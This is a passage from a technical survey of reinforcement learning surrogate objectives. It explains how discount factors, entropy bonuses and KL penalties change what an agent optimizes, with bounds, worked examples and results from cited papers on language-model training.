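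By contrast, discounting improved the undiscounted total in one of Samiei and colleagues' tasks, where an agent moves around a grid collecting 40 rewards of equal size. Of the discount factors they tried, the best was 0.938 when the rewards lay in tight clusters and 0.969 when they were more spread out. At γ = 1, the agent's objective is the undiscounted total itself, so a preference for early reward cannot explain why it did worse. The cause must lie in the learning, including the agent's limited information about the problem, because its table of values records its position and direction but not which rewards are left.

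Ma and colleagues isolated the effect of γ on the update itself. They took groups of training attempts in which every attempt had succeeded and calculated the average credit per turn at γ = 0.95 and γ = 1. They used the same attempts for both calculations, so only γ could change the result. The shortest attempt received the highest average credit in 92 to 94 per cent of groups at γ = 0.95, depending on the model, and in 5 to 16 per cent at γ = 1. This confirms that the discount pushes the model towards shorter attempts, but not how much of the lost success this causes.

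One way to tell whether the discount has changed only the preference is to score both trained policies by both objectives. If it has, the policy trained at 0.95 should complete fewer tasks but have the higher discounted return. If that policy is worse by both measures, something has also gone wrong in the learning.

The averages for AppWorld allow a rough version of this test. On medium tasks, for example, the undiscounted 9B model succeeded 78.7 per cent of the time but took 3.5 more turns than the discounted one. Multiplying its success rate by 0.95 for each extra turn gives 65.8 per cent, about the same as the discounted model's 64.8 per cent.

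| Model and tasks | Trained at γ = 0.95 | Trained at γ = 1, adjusted for extra turns |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, easy | 92.6 | 80.4 |
| 4B, medium | 69.0 | 61.0 |
| 4B, hard | 17.9 | 16.1 |
| 9B, easy | 88.6 | 84.2 |
| 9B, medium | 64.8 | 65.8 |
| 9B, hard | 9.8 | 13.5 |

At 4B, the discounted model scores higher in every group, as expected if it has learned to optimize the discounted objective. At 9B, it scores lower on hard tasks because the turns it saved don't make up for its lower success rate, even at γ = 0.95. The calculation is crude because the turn counts include failed attempts and the adjustment ignores the rewards for partial progress. ProCredit's credit also combines discounted and undiscounted parts, so at γ = 0.95 it does not correspond to a single discounted objective.

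Another of Ma and colleagues' experiments suggests a reason for the excess loss. They applied the discount only to groups in which every attempt had succeeded, where it should only favor the quicker attempts. This did not hurt the 4B model, but task completion fell from 78.2 to 73.6 per cent at 9B and from 78.7 to 74.3 per cent at 35B. The 9B model also took fewer turns on hard tasks, 28.1 instead of 31.2, and solved fewer of them, although the discount seldom applied to hard tasks because attempts at them seldom all succeed. Since the same network handles every task, it may learn to finish quickly on tasks it can already solve and then do the same on tasks that need more turns.

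## Why a shorter horizon can improve results

The agents that collected 40 rewards on a grid had a higher undiscounted total when they learned with a discount factor below one. A planner that knew the environment exactly and had unlimited computing time could plan for the original objective. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) studies planning with accurate models, where a shorter horizon saves computation but risks a worse plan. But a learner has to estimate how the environment works, and errors in its estimates have more influence when the horizon is long.

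### A gamble known from a few trials

Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that may yield 10 one step later. The designer wants the highest total reward, so the agent should gamble if the chance of winning exceeds 10 per cent. In nine out of ten such problems the chance is 5 per cent, and in the tenth it is 20 per cent. The agent doesn't know this. It watches some trials of the gamble, treats the observed frequency of wins as the true chance, and plans with a discount factor γ. It gambles when the frequency exceeds 1/(10γ), which is 10 per cent at γ = 1, 17 per cent at 0.6 and 25 per cent at 0.4.

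After five trials, the agent at γ = 1 accepts any gamble that has won at least once, which includes 23 per cent of the bad gambles. At γ = 0.4 it requires at least two wins, so it accepts only 2 per cent of the bad gambles, but it also refuses 74 per cent of the good ones instead of 33 per cent. The table shows the average loss in total reward, compared with an agent that knows the true chances.

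| Trials observed | γ = 0.4 | γ = 0.6 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.084 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| 25 | 0.078 | 0.045 | 0.067 |
| Unlimited | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |

The best discount factor rises with the amount of data. The lowest one gives the best results by the designer's own measure with five trials, but the worst with unlimited data, because the agent then refuses every good gamble. Discounting at γ = 0.6 improves results with 25 trials and eventually does no harm as the data grows, since a 20 per cent chance of 10 is still worth 1.2 after discounting.

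Low discount factors do well here because most of the gambles are bad, so it helps to be sceptical of delayed rewards. If good and bad gambles were equally common, the loss after five trials would be 0.37 at γ = 0.4 and 0.22 at γ = 1.

### A bound with two opposing terms

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) analyses this trade-off for any finite MDP. The learner samples n next states for each state and action, estimates the transition probabilities, and finds the best policy for the estimated model at a discount factor γ. The paper then evaluates that policy in the real environment at a higher discount factor, γ_e.

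They compare the effect of a high γ to overfitting, in which a flexible statistical model fits the noise in its data. For a fixed reward function, they count the policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one, barring ties, because the agent takes the largest immediate reward. The count never falls as γ rises, and with N states and A actions it usually reaches at least A^(N−2). For 10 states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. When there are fewer candidates, a noisy estimate can lead the planner to fewer wrong policies. In the gambling example, no estimate can make the agent gamble when γ is below 0.1.

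If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and Π_γ is the set of candidates, then with probability at least 1−δ the loss from any starting state is at most

$$\Big[\frac{1}{1-\gamma_e}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big]+\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2NA\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}} .$$

The bracketed term is the loss from planning for the wrong objective. It grows as γ falls and does not depend on n. The other term is the loss from estimation errors, which shrinks as γ falls and as data accumulate.

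With 10 states, two actions, γ_e = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, we can set the number of candidate policies to its maximum of 1,024. If H is the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), the bound becomes 100 − H + cH², where c is about 5.2/√n. The bound is lowest at H = 1/(2c), which grows with the square root of the amount of data.

| Samples per state and action | Best γ | Best horizon | Cost of the wrong objective | Cost of estimation errors |
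|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 3.0 | 97.0 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.896 | 9.6 | 90.4 | 4.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9896 | 95.8 | 4.2 | 47.9 |

These figures are far too pessimistic to use for choosing γ. No policy can lose more than 100 here, yet at γ = 0.99 and 10,000 samples the bound is 522. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, call the earlier bounds loose because they ignore the structure of the problem. In their own bound, the loss from optimizing the wrong objective is zero when the same policy is optimal for both the short and long horizons, as it is for γ = 0.6 in the gambling example. This loss is also small when actions hardly affect which state comes next.

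Jiang and colleagues found experimental support for the general shape of the bound. They generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and two actions, and gave the learner between 5 and 50 trajectories of ten steps each. In a typical problem, the loss measured at γ_e = 0.99 fell and then rose as γ increased. The best γ was higher with more data but on average stayed below 0.65.

The same pattern appeared when computation was scarce instead of data. In one experiment, a planner called UCT had an accurate simulator but could sample only a limited number of possible futures before each move. An intermediate planning depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

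### The discount as a penalty on large values

A regularizer is something added to an optimization problem to make its solution more stable. A familiar example from statistics is a penalty on large estimates. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) prove in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* that, for a common family of learning methods, lowering the discount factor is exactly equivalent to adding such a penalty.

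The simplest of these methods is temporal-difference learning. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it changes the estimate V(s) in proportion to r + γV(s′) − V(s). Multiplying this quantity by γ_e/γ and rearranging gives

$$\Big[\frac{\gamma_e}{\gamma}\,r+\gamma_e V(s')-V(s)\Big]-\frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{\gamma}\,V(s).$$

The bracket is the update for the higher discount factor, γ_e, with rewards scaled up. The last term pulls the estimate towards zero, as would a penalty of λV(s)², where λ = (γ_e−γ)/(2γ). Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 corresponds to scaling the rewards up by 10 per cent and setting λ = 0.05. With the learning rate adjusted to match, learning with the lower discount factor produces the same estimates at every step as learning with the higher one, the scaled rewards and the penalty.

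Amit and colleagues also trained simulated robots with at most 200,000 steps of experience and scored them by undiscounted total reward. With 200,000 steps, a discount factor γ of around 0.99 worked best, and with fewer steps, lower values generally did better. Keeping γ at 0.999 and adding a standard penalty on the network's weights sometimes helped more than lowering γ and sometimes less. In small grid worlds, the two methods gave similar gains. A designer short of data can therefore try an ordinary regularizer before changing the discount factor.

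### Regularization in the wrong places

Lowering γ regularizes every part of the problem equally, however much the learner knows about each. *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) shows why this is a defect. Suppose a planner keeps the discount factor γ_e but assumes that, at each step, there is a probability ε that the next state comes from some fixed distribution, whatever the agent does. The fixed distribution adds the same constant to the value of every action in every state, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The planner therefore chooses the same policy as it would in the original problem with discount factor (1−ε)γ_e. For example, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 gives the same policy as keeping 0.99 and assuming that the agent's actions have no influence on the next state in about one step in eleven.

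In Bayesian statistics, a prior belief of this kind acts like imaginary observations added to the real ones. For the equivalence to hold, the number of imaginary observations must be (γ_e−γ)/γ times the number of real ones, or 10 per cent of it in this case. An action that the learner has tried 500 times then gets 50 imaginary observations, while one it has tried five times gets half of one. A sensible prior would have less weight the more often the learner had tried an action. With five imaginary observations for each action, the prior would have a weight of 1 per cent for the familiar action and 50 per cent for the unfamiliar one.

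Rathnam and colleagues propose setting the weight separately for each state and action, at the value that minimizes the expected squared error in the estimated transition probabilities. This weight is K/(K+c), where c is the number of observations and K is larger when the next state is more random. If there are ten states and an action leads to two of them with probability one half each, K is 1.25. The weight is then 20 per cent after five observations and 0.25 per cent after 500. In practice the learner has to calculate K from its own estimates.

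In three small problems, a uniform prior, which adds the same number of imaginary observations everywhere, gave better policies than a lower discount over a range of strengths, even though the data were only mildly uneven. The separately chosen weights did about as well as the uniform prior or better, without any tuning. In a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours, the uniform prior and the lower discount performed similarly. The separate weights came close to the best result of either, so their main advantage there was removing the risk of choosing a bad setting.

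The later journal version, *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024), extends the equivalence to model-free methods, which learn values without estimating a model. In these methods, a lower discount factor makes the agent plan as if all actions were closer in value than the data imply. The remedy of choosing weights separately did worse here than using a single weight for all states and actions.

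### Why neural networks complicate the choice

When a neural network estimates the values, noise in the data explains only part of the benefit of a shorter horizon. In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots with PPO to maximize undiscounted reward over episodes of up to 1,000 steps. They varied only the discount factor of the critic (the network that estimates values), from 0.95 to 1. The best discount factor was always below 1, and a factor of 1 usually reduced performance.

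A lower discount makes the critic's training targets less noisy, so researchers reduced the noise in other ways to see whether a lower discount would still help. A discount below 1 still gave better results. They then gave the critic extra sampled transitions to states on which it had not trained. This did little harm at a discount of 0.99, but at 1 it caused large drops in performance in four of six tasks, which suggests that the critic generalized poorly to new states.

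Their explanation is that long-horizon values require internal features that are harder for a network to learn. To test this, they replaced the discounted critic with one that predicts the undiscounted reward over the next H steps. When the network learned only the horizons up to H, an intermediate H usually worked best. When it always learned all horizons up to 1,024 and the algorithm used only the prediction for H, a horizon of 1,024 was almost always among the best choices. The features were then the same for every H, so a shorter horizon still introduced bias but no longer had an advantage to offset it.

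A network can also fail to learn a good policy if the discount factor is too low. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) studied a chain of 50 states in which the same policy is optimal at every γ. Learning with a table of values produced that policy at every discount factor. With an approximation that shares parameters between neighbouring states, performance collapsed when γ was below some threshold, even though the approximation could represent the correct values.

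Van Seijen and colleagues attribute the poor performance of low discount factors to how much the difference in value between the best and second-best actions varies between states. The usual explanation is that these differences are too small, but multiplying all rewards by 100, which makes them 100 times larger, did not help. In a corridor with a reward at one end, the difference shrinks by a factor of γ with each step away from the reward. Over 49 steps, it shrinks by a factor of 1.6 at γ = 0.99 and about 56,000 at γ = 0.8. A network that minimizes its average squared error may make errors of similar size everywhere, and these would be much larger than the differences far from the reward.

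Learning the logarithm of the values makes the differences more even, and the approximation then worked at every discount factor tested on the chain. On six Atari games, the logarithmic version of the DQN algorithm worked best at γ = 0.96, while the ordinary one worked best at 0.99. Much lower discount factors, such as 0.5, did not improve the overall results.

### As data accumulate

*HaM-World* (2026) also finds that a longer horizon can hurt performance. Its agent uses a learned model of its environment to plan a fixed number of steps ahead, acts, and then plans again. The paper varied only the number of steps and kept the trained model unchanged. The best number was between 6 and 14 on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of them was 9 to 86 per cent lower than at the standard setting of six, which the paper attributes to prediction errors that build up along the plan. The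 experiment limits planning depth rather than discounting later rewards, and some of the drop may occur because a longer plan is harder to search with the same number of samples.

Lefebvre and Durand argue that short horizons should be especially useful when the agent cannot see the full state. Lumping several states together tends to reduce both the agent's apparent influence over what comes next and the differences in value between situations, so shortening the horizon does less harm to performance.

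The best γ therefore depends on how much data the learner has, and a value tuned on a small dataset can be too low for a larger one. Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing γ by cross-validation. They use one part of the data to find policies at several discount factors, then score those policies at γ_e in a model estimated from the rest. In their random problems, this came close to the best fixed γ at every dataset size, although scores from a small validation set are biased.

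Some advantages of a lower γ remain however much data the agent has. Features for long horizons may be hard to learn even with unlimited simulated experience. A low γ can also work better when there is a deadline, even if the agent knows the environment perfectly. In one of van Seijen and colleagues' tasks, the agent had 12 steps to collect several objects. Under the optimal policy for a high γ, the agent went for a large, distant reward first and ran out of time, while under the optimal policy for a low γ, it took the nearer reward first and collected everything.

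When scarce data is the only reason to lower γ, the benefit shrinks as the estimates improve, but the algorithm still optimizes the shorter-horizon objective. After a million trials, the agent with γ = 0.4 has an almost exact estimate of how often the good gamble pays off, but it still doesn't take the gamble.

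## Entropy and KL penalties

An entropy bonus or a KL penalty acts directly on the policy and, unlike a lower discount factor, does not change the weights on later rewards.

The entropy of a policy π in state s is

$$\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

with natural logarithms. It is zero when the policy always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, log A, when all A actions are equally likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution p from a reference q is

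$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence KL(p ‖ q) between two action distributions p and q is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. If q gives all A actions the same probability, the divergence is log A minus the entropy of p. An entropy bonus is therefore the same as a KL penalty towards the uniform policy, apart from a constant, as long as every state offers the same number of actions.

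### The optimal policy under each penalty

Take a single decision with a reward r(x) for each option x, a reference policy π₀ and a penalty weight β. The surrogate objective for a policy p is the expected reward minus β times D(p‖π₀). Define

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β log(π\*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective, the terms in π₀ cancel and leave

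$$\mathbb E_p[r]-\beta D(p\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta\log Z-\beta D(p\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on p, and the second is zero only when p = π\*. So π\* is the unique optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, by Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), applies this result to language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similar proof.

With a uniform reference and a temperature τ in place of β, the optimal probabilities are proportional to exp(r/τ). In an MDP, the value of an action takes the place of the reward. As Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, explain, the best policy under an entropy bonus is

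$$\pi_\tau(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q_\tau(s,a)/\tau},$$

where Q_τ counts the future entropy bonuses as well as the future rewards.

In language-model training, implementations usually spread the KL penalty over the tokens of an answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the penalty for each token as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the reference. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the same ratio for the whole answer, so the formula for π\* applies to whole answers. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any multi-step generator whose total reward depends only on the finished product. Earlier work had reported that KL-regularized learning missed parts of π\* in a simple test. Deleu and colleagues traced the failure to a reward function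 that broke this condition, and the method found the right distribution once they corrected the reward.

### What the regularizers buy

Without a regularizer, several policies can be equally good, and a tiny change in the rewards can make the best policy change abruptly. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, blames such ties for some of the brittle behavior of language models after reinforcement learning. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 1.01. The best policy always takes the second action, but never takes it if its value falls to 0.99. With an entropy bonus at τ = 0.1, the same change lowers the probability of the second action only from 52.5 to 47.5 percent. Xu proves that, in general, the bonus makes the best policy vary continuously with the rewards, but the resulting policy earns less reward.

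A regularizer can also speed up learning. Chi and colleagues describe problems in which ordinary gradient ascent needs a number of updates doubly exponential in the effective horizon to bring the error below 0.15. Natural policy gradient, which rescales each update, has an error bound proportional to 1/T after T updates. With an entropy bonus of weight τ and a learning rate η, the bound on the distance from the regularized optimum is multiplied by 1−ητ at each update. However, this faster convergence is to the surrogate's optimum, and Chi and colleagues note that raising the learning rate during training also gives exponential convergence without changing the objective.

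### The cost when γ approaches one

Let V be the ordinary discounted return and V_τ the return with entropy bonuses included. Each step's bonus lies between 0 and τ log A, and the discount weights add up to 1/(1−γ), so

$$V(\pi^*)\le V_\tau(\pi^*)\le V_\tau(\pi_\tau)\le V(\pi_\tau)+\frac{\tau\log A}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here π\* is the best policy without the bonus. The first inequality holds because bonuses are never negative, the second because π_τ maximizes V_τ, and the third because the bonuses are bounded. The regularized policy therefore loses at most τ log A/(1−γ) of discounted reward.

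With four actions and τ = 0.01, this bound, τ log A/(1−γ), is 1.4 at γ = 0.99 and 14 at γ = 0.999. For fixed τ, it grows without limit as γ approaches one. Multiplying it by 1−γ gives a bound on the loss per step of τ log A, which does not depend on γ. With the same scaling, the surrogate approaches average reward plus τ times average entropy as γ approaches one, which still differs from the designer's objective. Keeping the bound on the discounted loss constant requires reducing τ in proportion to 1−γ.

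The actual loss is often much smaller. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that it shrinks roughly like e^(−Δ/τ) as the temperature τ falls, where Δ is the smallest amount an agent can lose by taking one wrong action and acting optimally afterwards. For example, with one state and two actions that give rewards of 1 and 0, Δ is 1. At τ = 0.1, the agent then takes the wrong action less than once in 20,000 steps and loses about 0.00005 per step, compared with the simpler bound of 0.07.

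This faster rate may only appear at very low temperatures. The upper bound also contains a power of 1/τ whose exponent can grow like 1/(1−γ). With four actions, a uniform reference, one best action in each state, γ = 0.99 and Δ = 1, the exponential only begins to outweigh that power when τ is below about 0.001.

### A preference for having options

An entropy bonus can change which states an agent seeks out, because a state with more actions allows a larger bonus. Suppose an agent picks one of two rooms and then stays there forever, pressing one button per step. The first room has a single button, which gives a reward of 1. The second has ten buttons, each of which gives a reward of 0.8. At τ = 0.1, pressing the ten buttons at random earns a bonus of 0.1 × log 10 ≈ 0.23 per step. The surrogate is therefore 1.03 per step in the second room and 1 in the first.

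| γ | Chance of choosing the second room | Discounted reward lost | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 94% | 1.69 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | over 99.9% | 19.8 | 23.0 |

Raising γ makes the agent more likely to choose the wrong room, because the small advantage in bonuses accumulates over a longer horizon while the temperature stays the same. The loss also comes close to the bound in this problem.

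The ten buttons all do the same thing, so the best policy under the surrogate depends on whether the designer lists them as ten actions or one. A KL penalty towards a policy that picks the rooms and buttons uniformly avoids this defect, since pressing buttons at random incurs no penalty in either room. With β = 0.1, the agent would choose the first room 88 per cent of the time at γ = 0.5 and almost always at γ = 0.9.

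Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, found a similar effect in simulated control tasks. In their introductory example, actions range continuously from −1 to 1. At the start, actions in the lower half of the range lead to a good state and those in the upper half to a bad one. In the good state, actions in the middle tenth of the range earn 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1, so the agent can choose at random from a range ten times as wide without losing reward. This raises the entropy by log 10, or about 2.3, which at a temperature of 1 outweighs the difference of 2 in reward. SAC, a popular algorithm that uses an entropy bonus, settled on actions that lead to the bad state. PPO, which they use as the standard method without an entropy objective, settled on actions that lead to the good state.

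The wrong choice is optimal under the surrogate, so exploration does not explain this result and more training would not correct it. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for any MDP with continuous actions, one can add states that leave the true optimal policy unchanged but make the entropy-regularized optimum as bad as the worst policy in the original problem. The added states need carefully chosen rewards, so the theorem does not establish how often such states occur in practice.

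Their experiments suggest that some real control problems contain them. Over five random seeds, SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor with realistic dynamics and controlling a four-legged robot. At some moments in these tasks, only a narrow range of actions avoids failure. In one such moment, when the vehicle was about to leave its path, SAC's values favored an action that took it further off, while values learned from the same data without the bonus favored steering back.

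SAC and PPO differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone would be weak evidence. But Zhang and colleagues also modified SAC to ignore the bonus wherever the two sets of values disagreed strongly, and its performance on the vehicle and the quadrotor improved. Ordinary SAC beat PPO on three other tasks. In one of them, the agent had to get around a wall, and PPO got stuck behind it. Favoring actions that looked worse at the time helped SAC find a better policy.

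### How strongly a KL penalty holds a model back

For language models, the reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning. Suppose it gives the only correct answer to a question with probability a, and the reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for every other. Under the optimal policy, the probability of the correct answer is

$$\mu=\frac{a\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-a+a\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

If a is 0.001, the model ends up answering correctly about 96 per cent of the time at β = 0.1 but only 13 per cent at β = 0.2.

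| Starting probability | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.3% | 13% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

Raising an answer's probability from 0.001 to 1 requires a KL divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9. The resulting penalty is 1.38 at β = 0.2, which is more than the reward, but only 0.69 at β = 0.1. The argument that bounded the loss from an entropy bonus applies here too. Müller and Cayci show that the loss is at most the penalty weight times the divergence between the reference and the nearest optimal policy. This bound is 1.38 at β = 0.2 and 0.69 at β = 0.1, while the actual losses are 0.87 and 0.04.

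The effect of a given β therefore depends on the question. At β = 0.2, the penalty hardly limits the model on a question it already gets right half the time, but prevents it from mastering one it rarely gets right. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, suggests choosing a target success rate and calculating β from it. A target of 90 per cent requires a β of about 0.23 if the model starts at 10 per cent, and 0.45 if it starts at 50. The designer first has to estimate the starting rate, for example by checking a batch of the model's answers.

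### Which optimum a vanishing penalty selects

As the temperature approaches zero, the regularized policy converges to an optimal policy for the unregularized problem. If several policies are optimal, the regularizer determines which one is the limit, much as a vanishing discount breaks ties between policies with the same gain. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a vanishing entropy bonus selects the optimal policy with the most entropy, averaged over the states it visits, and that this policy is unique. Müller and Cayci prove the corresponding result for a KL penalty, which selects the optimal policy closest to the reference.

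Suppose a question has two correct answers, to which the starting model gives probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01. Every mixture of the two has the same expected reward. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so they approach 75 and 25 per cent as the penalty's weight β approaches zero. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) stresses that the ratio is the same at every β, and contrasts this with a training method whose optimum can exaggerate it.

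Unlike a discount in a finite MDP, the penalty has no threshold beyond which the policy is exactly optimal. With an entropy bonus at any positive temperature, the policy takes every available action with some probability, so it loses some reward if any action is inferior.

One remedy is to lower the temperature during training. Zeng and colleagues do this in a two-level problem, where one optimizer designs the reward and an agent learns from it. Their method converges to a stationary point of the original problem, while a fixed bonus generally gives a worse solution. But their bound on the number of samples needed to reach an accuracy of ε grows like ε^(−10) with a falling temperature, compared with ε^(−3) for solving the regularized problem at a fixed temperature.

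A model of limited capacity may also miss the selected policy. Dymetman shows this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, that are correct if the first and last symbols match. A vanishing penalty should keep all nine correct sequences in their original proportions, but the model cannot represent that distribution because its third symbol depends only on its second. At β = 0.2 it put 97 per cent of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it put 97 per cent on 000 alone. Such a model can easily memorize one correct sequence, and as β falls, any gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty for losing variety.

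### Is the KL penalty part of the goal?

Section two's rough test for discounts also applies to β. Would the designer object to a different β if the algorithm could find the optimum equally reliably at any value?

Korbak and colleagues argue in effect that the designer would want the KL penalty even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Maximizing expected reward alone leads a language model to produce only the highest-scoring text, and they would not want a model that always gives the same output. With a KL penalty, the optimum has the form of a Bayesian update, in which the starting model is the prior and exp(r/β) is the evidence. The goal is then this updated distribution, and the penalty is part of its definition. They concede that in tasks such as translation, a user may want only the single best output, but reply that a full distribution is still useful for measuring the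 model's uncertainty.

Although the equivalence is exact, the updated distribution may not be what the designer wants. Changing β changes the strength of the evidence, and Bayes' rule does not determine how much evidence a reward of 1 represents. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on choosing such settings. A suitable β expresses part of the goal if the designer wants variety. But a policy that succeeds 13 per cent of the time, even if it is a correct posterior, is a poor result for a designer who only wants correct answers.

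The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a different reason for the penalty. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and a policy that maximizes the reward model's scores may exploit its errors. The penalty limits the damage by keeping the policy close to the starting model. On this account, the penalty is a means of pursuing the original objective, which is what people actually prefer. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) adds stable training and fluent text to the usual reasons. It also notes that once a model is close to the optimum of the penalized objective, making bad outputs rarer lowers the value of that objective.

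Evidence is mixed on whether an explicit penalty protects against a flawed reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that the penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. At the same divergence, models trained with the penalty scored higher on the reward model but no higher on the true reward. Nicolicioiu and colleagues observe that models trained without a penalty usually stay near their starting point, because developers rarely train them to convergence.

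For mathematics and programming, an automatic checker often replaces the reward model, which weakens the case for using a KL penalty as protection. Dymetman notes that some recent work drops the penalty because it unnecessarily restrains long reasoning. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty changed the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model relatively little under several training methods, including GRPO. Training with GRPO and no penalty raised the model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 41 to 54 per cent.

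*APO* (2025) found a larger effect in a model that handles both images and text. Without the penalty, the model did better on a visual mathematics benchmark for most of training, but its score later declined, while the penalized model's score kept rising. The penalized model also did better throughout on general benchmarks, which training did not reward. If a designer cares about those other abilities, the checker's score leaves out part of the goal, and the penalty stands in for that part. The penalty also stands in for variety when the designer values it. Dymetman cites several studies in which training with a checker raised the success rate of a single attempt but lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, sometimes to below the starting model's.

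### Moving the reference

Some methods keep the penalty but regularly replace the reference with the current model, as Ayoub and colleagues did in their experiments with discounted reasoning. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) analyses the case where each round's optimum becomes the next round's reference and β stays fixed.

If each round reaches its optimum, it multiplies the probability of every answer by exp(r/β) again. After m rounds, the policy is

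$$\pi_m(x)\propto\pi_0(x)\,e^{m\,r(x)/\beta},$$

which is the optimum for a single round with a penalty weight of β/m. In the example with a starting probability of 0.001 and β = 0.2, the success rate is 13 per cent after one round, 96 per cent after two and 99.97 per cent after three. The expected reward cannot fall from one round to the next, because the model could always keep its current policy and pay no penalty. Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, establish the same property for a broader class of control problems, where repeatedly solving the penalized problem recovers the original objective.

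A moving reference turns the KL penalty into a limit on the speed of learning. This suits a designer who trusts the reward, but it removes the protection that a fixed reference gives against errors in the reward. Suppose a good answer has a starting probability of 0.01 and a reward of 1, while a bad answer has a starting probability of 0.000001 and, because of an error in the reward model, a reward of 1.1. With a fixed reference and β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the bad answer about once for every 3,700 times it gives the good one. If each round instead uses the previous round's policy as its reference, the bad answer's frequency relative to the good one grows by a factor of e per round, and after ten rounds the bad answer is more than twice as common.

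## Which guarantees carry over to the original objective

Proofs that an algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy usually apply to the surrogate objective, which includes the discount and penalties. The designer needs to know how well that policy does on the original objective. A short argument relates performance on the two objectives, but one of its premises often fails.

### The transfer argument

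Let J(π) be the original objective and K(π) the surrogate. Suppose that K(π) is within ε of J(π) for every policy, and that the algorithm returns a policy π̂ whose surrogate value is within δ of the best. If π\* is the best policy for J, then

$$J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ K(\hat\pi)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ K(\pi^*)-\delta-\varepsilon$$

$$\ge\ J(\pi^*)-\delta-2\varepsilon .$$

The middle step holds because K(π\*) cannot exceed the highest surrogate value. The other two steps, one for each policy, hold because J and K are close. So the loss is at most δ + 2ε, and it can be that large if K(π̂) is ε above J(π̂) and K(π\*) is ε below J(π\*).

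Some surrogates, such as those with entropy bonuses or KL penalties, only overestimate or only underestimate the original objective, which removes one of the two ε's from the bound. If the reference policy gives the best answer zero probability, the KL penalty on that answer is infinite, and a proof about the penalized objective does not guarantee that the algorithm will find that answer.

The premise also requires J and K to be on the same scale. In the two-loop problem at γ = 0.99, comparing the discounted returns directly with the gains would require an ε of 38.8. Multiplying the returns by 1−γ before the comparison reduces ε to 0.008. δ must be multiplied by the same factor, so if an algorithm choosing between these two policies comes within 5 of the best discounted return, it loses at most 0.05 + 0.016 = 0.066 of gain. Going left would lose 0.2, so the algorithm must have chosen right.

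Even when scaled correctly, a discounted return is rarely close to the gain for *every* policy. Suppose an agent earns nothing in its first state and 1 per step forever after leaving it, and a policy leaves with probability q at each step. Any positive q gives a gain of 1, but at γ = 0.99 and q = 0.0001, the scaled discounted return is only 0.0098. A smaller q produces the same gap at any higher γ below one, so no discount factor below one satisfies the premise with a useful ε.

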